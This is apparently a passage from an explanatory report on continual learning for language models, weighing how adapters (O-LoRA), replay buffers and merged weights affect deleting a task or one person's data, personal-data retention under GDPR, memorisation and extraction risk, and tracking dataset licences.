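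Merging stops serving costs from growing but eliminates the separate module. The developer can still subtract A_jB_j from the merged weights if they have kept both factors. Discarding each B, which O-LoRA doesn't need for later training, would halve the storage but make the subtraction impossible. A developer who expects deletion requests should keep the original W and both factors of every adapter so they can rebuild the merged model without the deleted task.

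Deleting a task's adapter may not remove every trace of the task from O-LoRA. Later adapters were trained while the deleted one was active, so their weights partly depend on it. They may also have learned to compensate for its effects and could perform worse without it. Progressive Prompts has the same problem.

Deletion is hardest for a model trained with replay. Removing a ticket from the buffer prevents further training on it but doesn't undo earlier training. The developer could return to a checkpoint from before the support-ticket task and retrain on every later task, but the data for those tasks may be gone too. With full fine-tuning, keeping a checkpoint before each of eight tasks would take 108 GB, compared with 1.1 MB for the buffer.

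Separate modules make it easy to delete a whole task, but deletion requests often come from one person. If thousands of customers contributed to the ticket-sorting adapter, the developer has to retrain it without that person's records or delete it for everyone. Retraining requires the remaining records, which the developer may have planned not to keep. Giving each large customer its own adapter would limit the problem, but each adapter would take up 8.4 MB of storage.

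### Personal data in buffers and weights

A replay buffer keeps real records for as long as the model continues to learn. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows organisations to keep identifiable personal data only as long as their purpose requires, and it gives people a right to erasure in some circumstances. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office advises organisations to set standard retention periods and regularly review what they still need. Preventing forgetting is a purpose with no natural end date, so a developer should be able to explain why each record is in the buffer and when it will be removed.

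For privacy, which examples are stored matters more than how many. SuRe favours text that the model predicts poorly, which could include rare names, account numbers and unusual complaints. A random buffer of the same size may contain less identifying information, though Hazard and colleagues did not test this. Converting records into activations doesn't protect privacy if the developer also keeps the text, as Ning and colleagues do by storing token IDs with the activations.

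Ning and colleagues' other variant stores no old examples. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into more interpretable features, and keeps a 197 KB record of how much each feature matters to a task. This record should reveal much less about any one person than a transcript would, but the researchers didn't run privacy tests on it.

Wang and colleagues list privacy as an advantage of O-LoRA because the method stores no user data for replay. That removes one copy of the data, but the adapter is still trained on the same records. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of word-for-word training passages from GPT-2, some containing names, telephone numbers and email addresses. Their attack could recover text that appeared in only one training document.

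An adapter is much smaller than GPT-2 but still has room for personal data. If the earlier estimate of two to four bits per parameter applies to adapters, 4.2 million parameters could store about one to two megabytes, as much as the whole 1% TRACE buffer. This is an upper limit, and most of the capacity presumably goes to the task. A ticket-sorting adapter learns to output only labels, so memorising the tickets would help it little. A summarisation adapter is riskier because its outputs contain details from the source. One TRACE summary includes a company's name, the value of its contract and the contract number.

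Replay may increase the risk that a model memorises the few records kept for it. In Chen and colleagues' training schedule, a first-task example kept in an ordinary replay buffer would be used in training 40 times, compared with five for an example that was not stored. Generated replay can also repeat private text, so using it doesn't automatically satisfy a deletion request.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, concluded in December 2024 that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant, which requires a case-by-case assessment. The question of anonymity also applies to adapters and generators. Xia and colleagues recommend filtering private information before it enters a model's memory and auditing what the memory retains.

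Developers need similar records for licences. If a dataset's licence expires, the developer has to know which buffer examples came from it and which modules trained on them. Even if the buffer is deleted, whether the developer may keep using those modules depends on the licence. Labelling every stored example and module with its source, permitted uses and expiry date takes a few bytes each, but developers have to do it while they still have the original data.
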